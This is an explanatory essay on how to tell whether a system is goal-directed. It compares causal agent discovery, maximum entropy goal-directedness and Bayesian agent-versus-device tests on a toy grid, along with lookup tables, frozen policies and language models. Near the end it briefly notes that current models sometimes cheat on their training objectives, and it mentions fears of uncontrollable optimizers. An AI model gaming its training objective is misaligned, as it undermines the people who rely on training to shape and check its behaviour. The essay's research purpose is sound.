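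This works for systems that learn over many runs. It is less helpful for the planner, which gets its target from outside. The target looks like a mechanism if it stays fixed for a thousand runs and then changes, and like an observation if it changes before every run, even though the planner does the same computation in both cases.

### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues say that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. The variables in their example are the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if readings had to be on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the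 thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer draws the blueprint to produce it.

If the causal model of the grid omits the variable for whether the piece reaches the target, position becomes the planner's utility, but the planner is still an agent. The script and the state table have no edges into their policies whether or not the model includes that variable, although adding their writer to the model would create such an edge.

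The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. In actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed graph contains two agents, since the actor's objective is a high estimate and the critic's is an accurate one. Neither has reward itself as its objective. A coarser graph without the critic contains one agent, whose objective is reward. Kenton and colleagues call both graphs accurate, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove it for the coarser one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Every rule change in the coarse graph has a counterpart in the detailed graph that gives the same distribution of results.

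The same paper calls a variable's mechanism independent if its policy is the same whatever the other mechanisms are, which is true of both the script and the state table. It proves that combining such variables into one larger unit never produces an agent that adapts, provided that the combined description keeps different inputs distinct and that each intervention on it corresponds to one on the parts. Under those conditions, lumping many state tables into one variable can't turn them into an agent.

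### Yes, no and degrees

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives only a yes or a no, whereas Dennett's view of agency allows for degrees. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how well the pursuit of a goal predicts behaviour. They concede that the measure covers only the conditions in which they observe the system, where a goal can fit behaviour by coincidence. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might expose such a coincidence.

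Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, keep the causal definition and turn it into a scale. They require a system to choose actions that serve an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. The adaptation must maintain or improve performance, which would exclude the perverse planner that heads away from its target. The scale has three levels of adaptation. At the lowest, a self-driving car adjusts its driving to conditions. At the next, a robotic gripper updates its grasping policy after failures, and at the highest, a person can abandon a whole strategy and try another. A device that can't adapt at all, such as a thermostat, is not on the scale, so the state table is still excluded.

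Other definitions count the state table as an agent, but only trivially. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map that gives a policy for each possible change to the environment. The state table qualifies by giving the same policy every time, but it is not "robustly capable", a further condition that requires the best policy after every change. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' initial definition, any variable counts as an agent if it is assigned a utility function that rates all outcomes the same, because every policy is then optimal. They call such an agent trivial. A non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which the state table does not do.

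They also show how one might measure how well a system fits the description of an agent. In a simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on pollution levels. The researchers change the citizens' preferences, predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent, and compare the error with that of a forecast that nothing will change. Treating countries as agents cuts the error by 88.6% when each country adopts its median vote, and by 95% under a scheme that charges voters for their effect on others. When a random citizen decides, treating countries as agents increases the error by 9.3%. The simulation concerns groups, but the same approach could grade a policy by how well a supposed goal predicts its response to rule changes. The state table would do badly on such a test, because its policy doesn't change when the rules do, as it should if the table wanted to reach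 the target.

### Tests on trained systems

MacDermott and colleagues call Kenton and colleagues' algorithm theoretical, and nobody seems to have run it in full on a trained AI system. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 do part of what the algorithm requires by changing goals or rules.

*EVOKE* (2026) trains language models to act by changing the goal while keeping everything else the same. On a checkout page, the model should place the order if the goal is to buy now and go back to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. A rule based only on the page can't be right in both cases. The state table has the same problem at (5,0), where it should go up if the target is (5,5) and down if it is (5,−5). But *EVOKE* uses these changes to train a policy that takes the goal as an input, so whether the trained system adapts depends on the labelling question above.

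In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), a system explores an environment to learn how it works, then enters a test phase in which one of the rules is different. This change is closer to swapping left and right. The instructions give the system notice of the change, which a fair test of adaptation requires.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) applies its own definition of agency to simulated running robots. The researchers freeze each trained policy, disturb the robot partway through the evaluation, and compute their measures from only the stream of states and actions. A frozen policy can't change in response to the disturbance, so under Kenton and colleagues' definition the experiment couldn't find an agent in the policy alone.

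*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the grid. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, walked through 300 grids with walls, ten times each. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which keeps the difficulty the same but changes which moves are right. None of their performance measures changed significantly. A state table for the original grids would mostly have failed on the new ones.

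So the model's moves follow the layout, as the planner's do. But the model read the layout in the text it was given, so the layout was an observation as much as a mechanism. The researchers changed where things were but kept the effect of each move the same.

Another of their experiments resembles a cut. In some grids the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always did. The researchers then removed the door, so the key no longer affected anything. A system that fetched the key only to open the door should ignore it. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Some of those pickups may have been on the way to the goal. But in a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. A terminal edge from the key would produce this pattern, but so would a key-fetching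 habit acquired in training.

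## Behavioural measures that side with the outcome score

Causal agent discovery finds an agent only if a policy changes when the rules change. Other measures are based on a different part of Dennett's view, that we may treat a system as having a goal whenever doing so helps us predict what it does. On the undisturbed grid, knowing the target helps us predict the script's moves as much as the planner's, because they make the same moves. These measures therefore rate the script and the state table as highly as the outcome scores do.

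### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour requires knowing what behaviour the goal predicts. A utility function alone doesn't determine that, because it doesn't specify how competent the system is or which of several equally good moves it will make.

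MacDermott and colleagues fill both gaps by assuming as little as possible. For each average utility that some policy could attain, they take the policy that attains it with the most randomness in its choices. This gives a range of model policies, including one that guesses and one that succeeds as often as anything can. MEG is the accuracy of whichever model best predicts the actual policy, minus the accuracy of uniform guessing:

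MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log₂ m(move) − log₂ (1/k) ) ]

Here m is a model policy, m(move) is the probability it gives to π's move, and k is the number of available actions. The sum is over the moves in a run, and E is the average over the situations π encounters.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time. The most random policy with that success rate behaves the same way, so it gives probability 0.8 to the mouse's moves toward the cheese and 0.2 to its moves away. Its average log score for predicting the mouse is −0.72 bits, against −1 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one two-way choice. (The paper uses natural logarithms and reports 0.19 and 0.69.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because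 its results are just as unlikely to happen by chance. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

### The script's 12.02 bits

In the grid, let the utility be 1 if the piece reaches (5,5) in time and 0 otherwise. The most random policy that always succeeds chooses evenly among the 252 successful routes, and it can do so one move at a time. At (0,0), half of the routes begin with "right", so it moves right with probability 1/2. At (1,0), 56 of the remaining 126 routes go right again, which gives 4/9. The next three right moves have probabilities 3/8, 2/7 and 1/6, and after that the model can only go up. The product is 1/252. Uniform guessing gives the script's sequence a probability of 1/4¹⁰, so

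MEG = log₂(4¹⁰ / 252) = 12.02 bits.

Models that sometimes miss their targets score worse because they put probability on sequences that fail. The state table and the planner make the same moves and get the same score. The table's 25 unused rows don't affect its score, since the average covers only situations the policy encounters.

This is also the outcome score against random moves. If nothing in the environment is random, every sequence of moves either succeeds or fails. Assuming that the system always succeeds rules out the failures and spreads their probability evenly over the successes. With S successes among N sequences, each success becomes N/S times as probable as under random moves. The outcome score is the logarithm of N/S, because random moves succeed with probability S/N.

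The outcome score and MEG differ when success is uncertain. A policy that reaches the target on half of its runs has an average outcome score of 6.01 bits but a MEG of 5.01 bits. The one-bit difference is the model's uncertainty about whether a given run will reach the target.

The two measures also differ when the environment is random. Kenton and colleagues' mouse on the ice always goes right and gets the cheese 70% of the time, while a mouse that picked a side at random would get it half the time. Its average outcome score is 0.7 bits. Its MEG is the full 1 bit, because going right is the only best choice and the ice causes the slips. The clockwork mouse also has a MEG of 1 bit.

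The 12.02 bits also depend on what information the model policies receive. The calculation gives them the piece's position before each move. Because the script ignores the position, a modeller could reasonably draw its graph with no information reaching the moves. A model without information must set the probabilities for each move separately and in advance, and any randomness would sometimes produce the wrong number of moves to the right. The only such models that always succeed therefore play one fixed sequence. One of them is the script itself, which predicts the script perfectly and raises the score to 20 bits, the maximum for ten moves with four options each. This more accurate description of the script makes it look more goal-directed than the planner.

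### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the system starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square.

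One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed MEG for the best policy in each version. It did this for the true reward and for the reward function that best explained the policy, among those a small neural network could find. The scores are in natural-log units, about 1.44 bits each.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
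| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The score falls unevenly, rising again between three squares and four. The right-hand column stays high because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. By definition, the best reward should never score below the true one if the network can represent both. The search therefore missed the best answer in the first row, where it scored 34.3, and MacDermott and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound.

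The same thing happens in the grid. If every cell reachable in ten moves up or right counted as a target, 1,024 sequences would succeed and the script's MEG would fall to 10 bits. The narrower hypothesis that the script is heading for (5,5) would still give 12.02 bits.

In the other experiment, the policy took a random action some fraction of the time. MEG for the true reward was 2.4 at 10% random actions, 0.20 at 50% and 0.008 at 90%. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is steep for one random move in ten, probably because the models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a random action is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. For the best reward found, MEG was 26.1 at 10% and also fell almost to zero as random actions became more frequent.

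### What MEG leaves open

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of MEG. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour aren't enough. The result also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If the goal may refer to the policy's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. One of their theorems states that if a system affects a variable only through intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variables. In the grid, the moves affect success only through the piece's path. If the utility rewards each cell on the script's path, with later cells rewarded more, the script is the only best policy and scores 20 bits.

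For lookup tables, MEG's most important limit is that it depends on the observed situations, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose a copy of the state table has one wrong row, with "left" at (5,0). The piece shuttles between (5,0) and (4,0) until its moves run out, and the score for reaching the target is practically zero, although 34 of the 35 rows are the same. Conversely, a table with good rows along one path and nonsense everywhere else would still score the full 12.02 bits.

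### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. The system can be described as a device, by how it maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by what it optimizes. An observer starts with even odds on the two descriptions, computes how probable the system's behaviour is under each, and updates by Bayes' rule.

In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions are lookup tables with 24 rows, one for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The agent descriptions say that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some unknown rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test strongly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were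 about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36. The experimenter had scripted all of the triangle's moves, including those that looked most like an agent's.

The same formulas apply to the grid, with a marker on (5,5) as the only goal and a piece that starts facing right. The agent description splits its probability evenly whenever two moves are equally good, which happens five times on the script's path, so the path has probability 1/32. Allowing for an unknown error rate divides this by 11, giving 1/352. The average over all device tables is 1/40,320. The script, the state table and the planner therefore all get odds of about 115 to 1 for an agent, a probability of 99%.

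Repetition reverses this result. By the 36th identical run the device description scores higher, because a device table can be fitted to the regularities of the route, while the agent description doesn't specify how ties are broken. The same reversal happens with the planner, which always breaks ties the same way. Only a planner that broke ties at random would continue to look like an agent. The method is measuring the regularity of the route, which is unrelated to whether anything computes it.

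Orseau and colleagues accept that a purely reactive system can look like an agent. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used without search. The network maps positions to moves through a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" describes its behaviour far more briefly. The same description would fit a lookup table that covered every Go position.

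Kenton and colleagues also point out that the method needs a long enough record. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, that choice is already as short as any description of it. The formulas then give both descriptions a probability of 1/2, and the observer learns nothing. Changing the rules can be informative even when the mouse makes only one choice per run, because the observer can see whether it switches sides when the cheese does, which a single run cannot show.

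### Optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimizing system that depends only on behaviour but still separates the script from the state table. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it stays there.

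The script behaves like the satellite. If we start the piece in each of the block's 35 cells, the script enters (5,5) from only the ten in the left-hand column and top row, because its path from those cells happens to cross the target. The state table gets there from all 35, so it passes the test when the piece is pushed, as long as the push leaves the piece inside the block with enough moves to finish.

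Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The state table is like the ball, since it copes with a change of position but not with a change in what the moves do. Flint counts both kinds of disturbance, so the planner, given the new map, is the more robust system. The definition can't turn this difference into a yes or no about agency, and it isn't meant to, since Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system without calling it a goal-directed agent.

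Flint's discussion of how easily one can redirect a system is closer to Kenton and colleagues' test. Redirecting the planner to (5,−5) requires changing one number, while redirecting the state table requires changing the row for (5,0) and writing 29 new rows for the cells below the starting row. Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but find it hard to use for locating decisions in a causal graph, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Flint's definition also doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

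### Whether the scores describe the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are technical. In "No Cheese", a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any system goal-directed towards everything outside its influence. Another example replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move, and a third replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes.

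MEG handles these examples better than the paper suggests. If every policy attains the same utility, the only model policy is uniform guessing, so any behaviour scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the case without cheese, but object that all behaviours are then "equally goal-directed". The behaviours are equal because they all score zero, which is the result one would want. The score is also zero in the black hole example if the utility depends only on ending up in the hole, whether or not the modeller draws an arrow from the mouse's choice to the result.

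Their objection about how precisely to state a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The script's behaviour is just as ambiguous. It scores 12.02 bits for the goal "reach (5,5)" and 20 bits for "reach (5,5) by way of (5,0)", because only one shortest route passes through that corner. The more closely the goal describes the path, the higher the script scores. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest limiting the variables a goal may mention or penalizing complicated utility functions. Either way, the modeller makes a choice that the behaviour doesn't determine.

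Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a formal model and a system, not a property of the system. They write, "If we probe for intentional behavior, we will of course find instances of it." *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more narrowly that a high MEG shows that a policy behaves much as if it were maximizing some utility function, but not that this function belongs to the system. This is plainly right for the script, which contains ten moves and no utility function. MacDermott and colleagues would be unlikely to object, because they treat utilities as hypotheses that an observer adds to a model, and a score as the evidence that certain variables provide.

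Looking inside the system doesn't obviously settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to recognize the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. That is evidence against reading goals off raw weights, though the classification is hard because very different weights can do the same task. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language model moving through a grid. From its internal activity, they recovered a rough map with the model's own position and the goal's location. A similar probe of the script would find no trace of (5,5), while the state table would contain it only implicitly, as the cell where the arrows in its rows meet.

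Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse can also be run as experiments. They ask whether it would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would go for cheese in another grid. Putting an obstacle on (5,0) can distinguish the script's two candidate goals in the same way. The planner, given the new map, takes another route to (5,5), so the corner was not part of its goal. The script bumps into the obstacle, climbs column 4 and ends at (4,5), which neither goal predicts.

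### One environment or several

MacDermott and colleagues leave applying MEG across interventions to future work, but the grid is small enough to do the calculation by hand. Suppose the target is at (5,5) or (5,−5) with equal probability, and each policy receives the target's location before the run. The script and the state table hit the target half the time. To apply Orseau and colleagues' method, the observer watches one run with each target and considers the goal of reaching the marked cell.

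| Measure | Target always at (5,5), all three policies | Two targets, script and state table | Two targets, planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome score | 12.02 bits | 6.01 bits | 12.02 bits |
| MEG | 12.02 bits | 5.01 bits | 12.02 bits |
| Probability that the system is an agent | 99% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

All three measures score the policies equally when there is one target and differently when there are two. Whether a measure is based on moves or results makes little difference. Orseau and colleagues' method reacts most sharply, because a single run in which the piece ignores the marker overturns the earlier evidence. MEG is an average, so rare failures barely lower it, as with an average outcome score. If the target moved in only one run in a hundred, the state table would still get 11.82 bits.

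The result also depends on which changes are tested. An observer could hold that the script's goal is (5,5), wherever the marker is. Moving the marker can't refute this, and the script keeps its 12.02 bits. The planner goes to two different cells, so the best goal that mentions only the final position gives it 11.02 bits, less than the script. MacDermott and colleagues anticipate this problem and write that, for a system that takes instructions, the variables the goal may refer to must include the instruction. Swapping left and right in half of the runs does refute the hypothesis about the script. The piece then reaches (5,5) only half of the time, and the score falls to 5.01 bits even for a goal that ignores the marker.

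Arghal and colleagues cite a theoretical result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design the environments. They doubt that these conditions hold for agents built on language models. One reason is that a system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal.

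Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour in familiar environments doesn't settle how it will behave in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in environments where it hasn't been observed. The bounds assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. Only the planner, not the state table, meets this assumption, and on an undisturbed grid an observer can't tell from their moves which of the two the bounds apply to.

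## Who adapts: the table, its maker or the frozen network

In the earlier examples, the rules always changed after somebody had written the script and the state table. Nothing rewrites either policy, so neither could respond. If left and right had swapped before the script was written, a writer who knew about it would have stored LLLLLUUUUU, and the script would have reached (5,5) on every run. The result of the causal test therefore depends on when the rules change and on whether the system under test includes whatever wrote the policy.

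### Before the search and after it

Suppose a search program writes the script. It receives a map and a target, tries the 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves in alphabetical order, with the letters ordered R, L, U, D, and stores the first one that reaches the target. With the ordinary map and the target at (5,5), the program stops at the 683rd sequence, RRRRRUUUUU. With left and right swapped, it stops at the 349,867th, LLLLLUUUUU. With the ordinary map and the target at (5,−5), it stops at the 1,024th, RRRRRDDDDD.

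The table below shows what happens when left and right swap at different times and the target stays at (5,5).

| When left and right swap | Map the program receives | Stored script | Where the piece ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Ordinary | RRRRRUUUUU | (5,5), hit |
| Before the search | New | LLLLLUUUUU | (5,5), hit |
| Before the search | Ordinary, now out of date | RRRRRUUUUU | (−5,5), miss |
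| After the search | Ordinary | RRRRRUUUUU | (−5,5), miss |
| After the search, and the program then runs again | New | LLLLLUUUUU | (5,5), hit |

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) name the two situations in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. An intervention is pre-policy if the agents learn of it before they choose their policies, so they can take it into account, and post-policy if it takes effect after they have chosen. To find the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then computes what the agents do. For a post-policy intervention, one computes what the agents do in the original game and then makes the change.

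One of their examples is a worker who may go to university and a firm whose automated hiring system sees whether the worker went. Half of all workers are hard-working, and a degree can be a sign of that. Now suppose a lottery decides who goes, so a degree carries no information about who is hard-working. If the firm knows about the lottery before its system settles on a hiring rule, the best rule is to offer everyone a job. If the firm doesn't know, the system keeps its old rule and may still treat a degree as a sign of hard work.

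In the third row of the table, the script misses even though the swap came before the search. Hammond and colleagues explain that the two kinds of intervention differ in what information the agents have when they decide, not in the order of events. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the idea to cases where each agent sees only some of the changes. For example, if the target moves to (5,−5) and left and right also swap, but the search program receives only the new target, it stores RRRRRDDDDD and the piece ends at (−5,−5).

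The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions differs slightly from the one between state changes and rule changes, although Kenton and colleagues match them up. Whether an intervention is pre-policy or post-policy depends on whether the policy's maker finds out in time, whatever the intervention changes. The two distinctions coincide for a mouse that learns from run to run, because it eventually finds out about any lasting change. They can differ for the script. A permanent swap of left and right is a rule change, but if nobody runs the search again, it is post-policy in every run, just as a push would be.

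### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to show that whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether its makers are included. Suppose somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the alteration would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

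They reach the same two conclusions about most systems produced by reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets a policy act, measures the reward and adjusts the policy to get more. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. After training, the policy is frozen and usually keeps doing what it learned, so by itself it is generally not an agent, for the same reason as the thermostat.

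Another of their examples is a system whose chosen actions a human may override. In their causal graph, the override rule affects the policy because a system that ignored the rule would generally do worse. The rule can affect a frozen policy only if it was in force during training. If a human starts overriding the system only after training, the system will still choose actions as if no one could override it.

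On the grid, the causal procedure finds an agent when the search program and the script are treated as one system. The stored moves change when the map or the target changes, so both have edges into the policy. If the program stores ten R moves by default whenever no sequence succeeds, the cuts give the same results as they did for the planner, and the resulting graph is the same. The planner computes a route before every move, while the search program computes one in advance, so a push can make the script fail but not the planner.

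The boundary could also include the programmer. The search program tries only sequences of ten moves. If the target moved to (6,6) and the limit rose to 12 moves, the program would find nothing, even with a correct map. The programmer would have set the length to 12, so the programmer is the one who adapts to that change. The definition doesn't set the boundary, so an observer has to specify which system the question is about. The observer also has to specify whether the maker is still at work, because a thermostat won't be redesigned if its designers have gone out of business.

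Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This explains the disagreement between the measures better than calling one of them wrong. The script's 12.02 bits of optimization are real, and the search program supplied them when it picked one of the 252 sequences that work.

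### Tracing the improbability

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" versus "Giant Lookup Table"), gives a general argument for looking at the table's maker. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. A table of everything a person would do in response to every possible input looks like an example, because it would write papers about consciousness using only a simple lookup program.

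Yudkowsky replies by asking where the table came from. He compares this to a game the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, tracing a toy's motion back to its wound spring, then to the boy who wound it, the food that gave the boy energy, and the sunshine that grew the food. One can trace improbability back in a similar way. Almost no tables behave like a person, so something must have selected this one.

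The obvious way to make such a table is to compute a human brain's response to every input from a complete description of that brain. In that case the papers about consciousness come from the brain's algorithm, and the table only relays them, as a phone relays a speaker's words.

Even if a random process produced the table, the source is whatever found it among the huge number of tables such a process produces, nearly all of them nonsense. If a philosopher insists that someone drew the right table by luck, Yudkowsky says that the philosopher is now the source, because the philosopher chose to talk about that table out of all the possible ones.

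The grid shows why it doesn't matter whether the maker writes the policy or finds it. Listing all 1,048,576 possible scripts takes no knowledge of the map or the target, and 252 of them work. Picking one that works means narrowing the list by a factor of about 4,200, which takes 12.02 bits of information. A maker who writes a working script from scratch has to supply the same 12.02 bits.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (not to be confused with Matt MacDermott), examines the claim that a trivial program could pass the test by looking up its replies. McDermott stipulates that sentient beings must not have made the table by acting out all the possible replies. A table made that way would be a recording of intelligent conversation, so we could learn little from its success about whether conversation requires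 intelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument was about consciousness, so extending it to goals needs a separate defence. A reader made that extension in a comment on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, suggesting that goal-directed behaviour must have gone into making, or at least specifying, the tic-tac-toe table. Shah agreed, replying that some goal picks out the wanted behaviour from all the possible ones, but that this goal need not be long-term or inside the AI system. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows at most that there was an agent somewhere earlier, not that the table itself is one.

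Researchers have since tried to turn this into a theorem. The *Agent-Structure Problem*, described on a topic page of the discussion forum LessWrong, is whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents, usually including some kind of search. Lookup tables are the standard objection to answering yes. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant allowed for them by letting the structure be in the table's causal history. Alex Altair's 2024 version excludes the tables from the start.

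### A table found by luck

Yudkowsky thinks that if someone did pull out the right table by chance, it wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One commenter, who had no objection to a conscious table, doubted that he was being entirely honest.

In the grid example, someone could pick ten moves at random and happen to get RRRRRUUUUU. The outcome score would still be 12.02 bits. The causal procedure would find no agent in the script alone. It would also find none in the script and its maker together, because a random draw doesn't depend on the map or the target. So a high outcome score doesn't guarantee that there was an agent at any point in the script's history.

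How worrying this is depends on the size of the table. About one random script in 4,200 hits the target, so a single script could plausibly succeed by luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 35-row state table, which takes a shortest route from every cell. Two of the four moves begin a shortest route in 25 of those cells, and only one does in the other ten. A random table therefore gets all 35 right with probability (1/2)²⁵ × (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in 35 trillion (45 bits). The more situations a table handles well, the stronger the evidence that something selected it.

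Selection can also happen after the scripts are drawn. If 10,000 people each draw a random script, two or three of the scripts will probably work. Suppose someone collects the scripts, tests them and publishes one that works. If left and right had been swapped, and the collector had tested on the swapped grid, the collector would have published a different script. The collector has done the search program's job, so a causal graph that includes the collector contains an agent. If nobody tests the scripts, no such agent exists, even though the same two or three scripts would still work.

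### Frozen weights and changing prompts

With language models, it is harder to say whether the maker does the adapting. Yudkowsky says that when a chatbot remixes amateur writing about consciousness, the conscious beings are the people who wrote the original text. A modern model's text also comes from people, through training, but the model can follow instructions that its makers never saw.

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. In ordinary use the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model takes a prompt, which is all the text so far, and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Prompts have a maximum length, so there is a finite number of them, and in principle somebody could write out the whole model as a table with one row for each prompt. In this strict sense every language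 model is a lookup table, and training filled in the rows before anyone used it.

But a language model often acts on a rule change described in its prompt. Suppose the prompt describes the grid and adds that left and right are swapped, and the model answers L where it would otherwise have answered R. We can describe this in two ways, as with the planner that reads its target from a screen.

If the prompt is an observation, the model's policy is the whole mapping from prompts to moves. The new sentence only selects a different row of that mapping, as a push does in the state table. The mapping hasn't changed, so on this reading the model hasn't adapted and isn't an agent.

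If we treat the prompt as news that the mechanism has changed, the model adapts. Its policy is the mapping from cells to moves that it follows under a given prompt, and this mapping changes from R to L at (0,0) because the moves now have different effects.

The second description better fits how the causal literature treats people. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because they would usually change what they do if suitably informed of a change, and they note that people are easy to inform in ordinary language. A person who hears that left and right are swapped can act on it within seconds. The strict reading also excludes too much. The planner's program is as fixed as a network's weights, so if a fixed program ruled out adaptation, the planner wouldn't be an agent either.

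Treating inputs as news can make simple devices look adaptive, since many of them take their targets as inputs. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 18 degrees changes its rule for switching the heater, which looks like adaptation to a new target. The causal procedure avoids this conclusion by cutting the switch off from its effects. With the heater disconnected, the thermostat still responds to the dial, although nothing it does makes a difference. The edge from the target is therefore not terminal, and the thermostat is still not an agent.

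The same check would work on a language model. An experimenter could tell the model that none of the four moves does anything, then ask it for moves with the target at (5,5) and again at (−5,5). If the model still went right for the first and left for the second, it would fail the check, as the thermostat does and as people do when they keep pressing the button of a broken lift.

The model responds to the prompt, not to the grid. If left and right swap and the prompt doesn't mention it, the model fails like the planner with the old map. If the prompt mentions a swap that never happened, the model plays LLLLLUUUUU and ends at (−5,5). The model adapts to the actual rules only if someone keeps the prompt accurate, and that person is part of the causal chain, like whoever gives the planner its map.

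A model that sees the results of its moves can sometimes do without that person. Suppose the limit were 12 moves instead of 10. The model presses R at (0,0), and the next prompt shows the piece at (−1,0). From there (5,5) is 11 moves away, so a model that correctly infers the new rule from this one mistake can still arrive on the last move. The state table can't do this even if it has a row for (−1,0), because its rows depend only on the current cell. The model's weights are also fixed, but its input includes the history of the run. A frozen policy can therefore respond to an unannounced rule change if its input contains evidence of the change and its training has prepared it to use that kind of evidence.

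### Tables of shallow circuits

The strict reading concerns only the mapping from prompts to outputs, and it is true of any program with a finite number of possible inputs and no memory between uses. Some people mean the stronger claim that language models work like tables inside.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, tries to explain why current models don't seem to behave as its author would have predicted. In 2019, the author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be almost uncontrollable optimizers that tirelessly pursue their goals. Current models sometimes cheat on their training objectives, but they don't seem to be like that. The obvious response is to wait, because they may be turning into full agents now.

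The essay proposes that a model is instead a huge collection of small, shallow circuits, which take few steps in sequence however much they do in parallel. For the largest GPT-3 model, which had a width of 12,288, it estimates that a matrix multiplication takes 13 or 14 sequential steps. The circuits can pass results to one another, and the network stores more of them than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Some equally shallow process selects which circuits to use.

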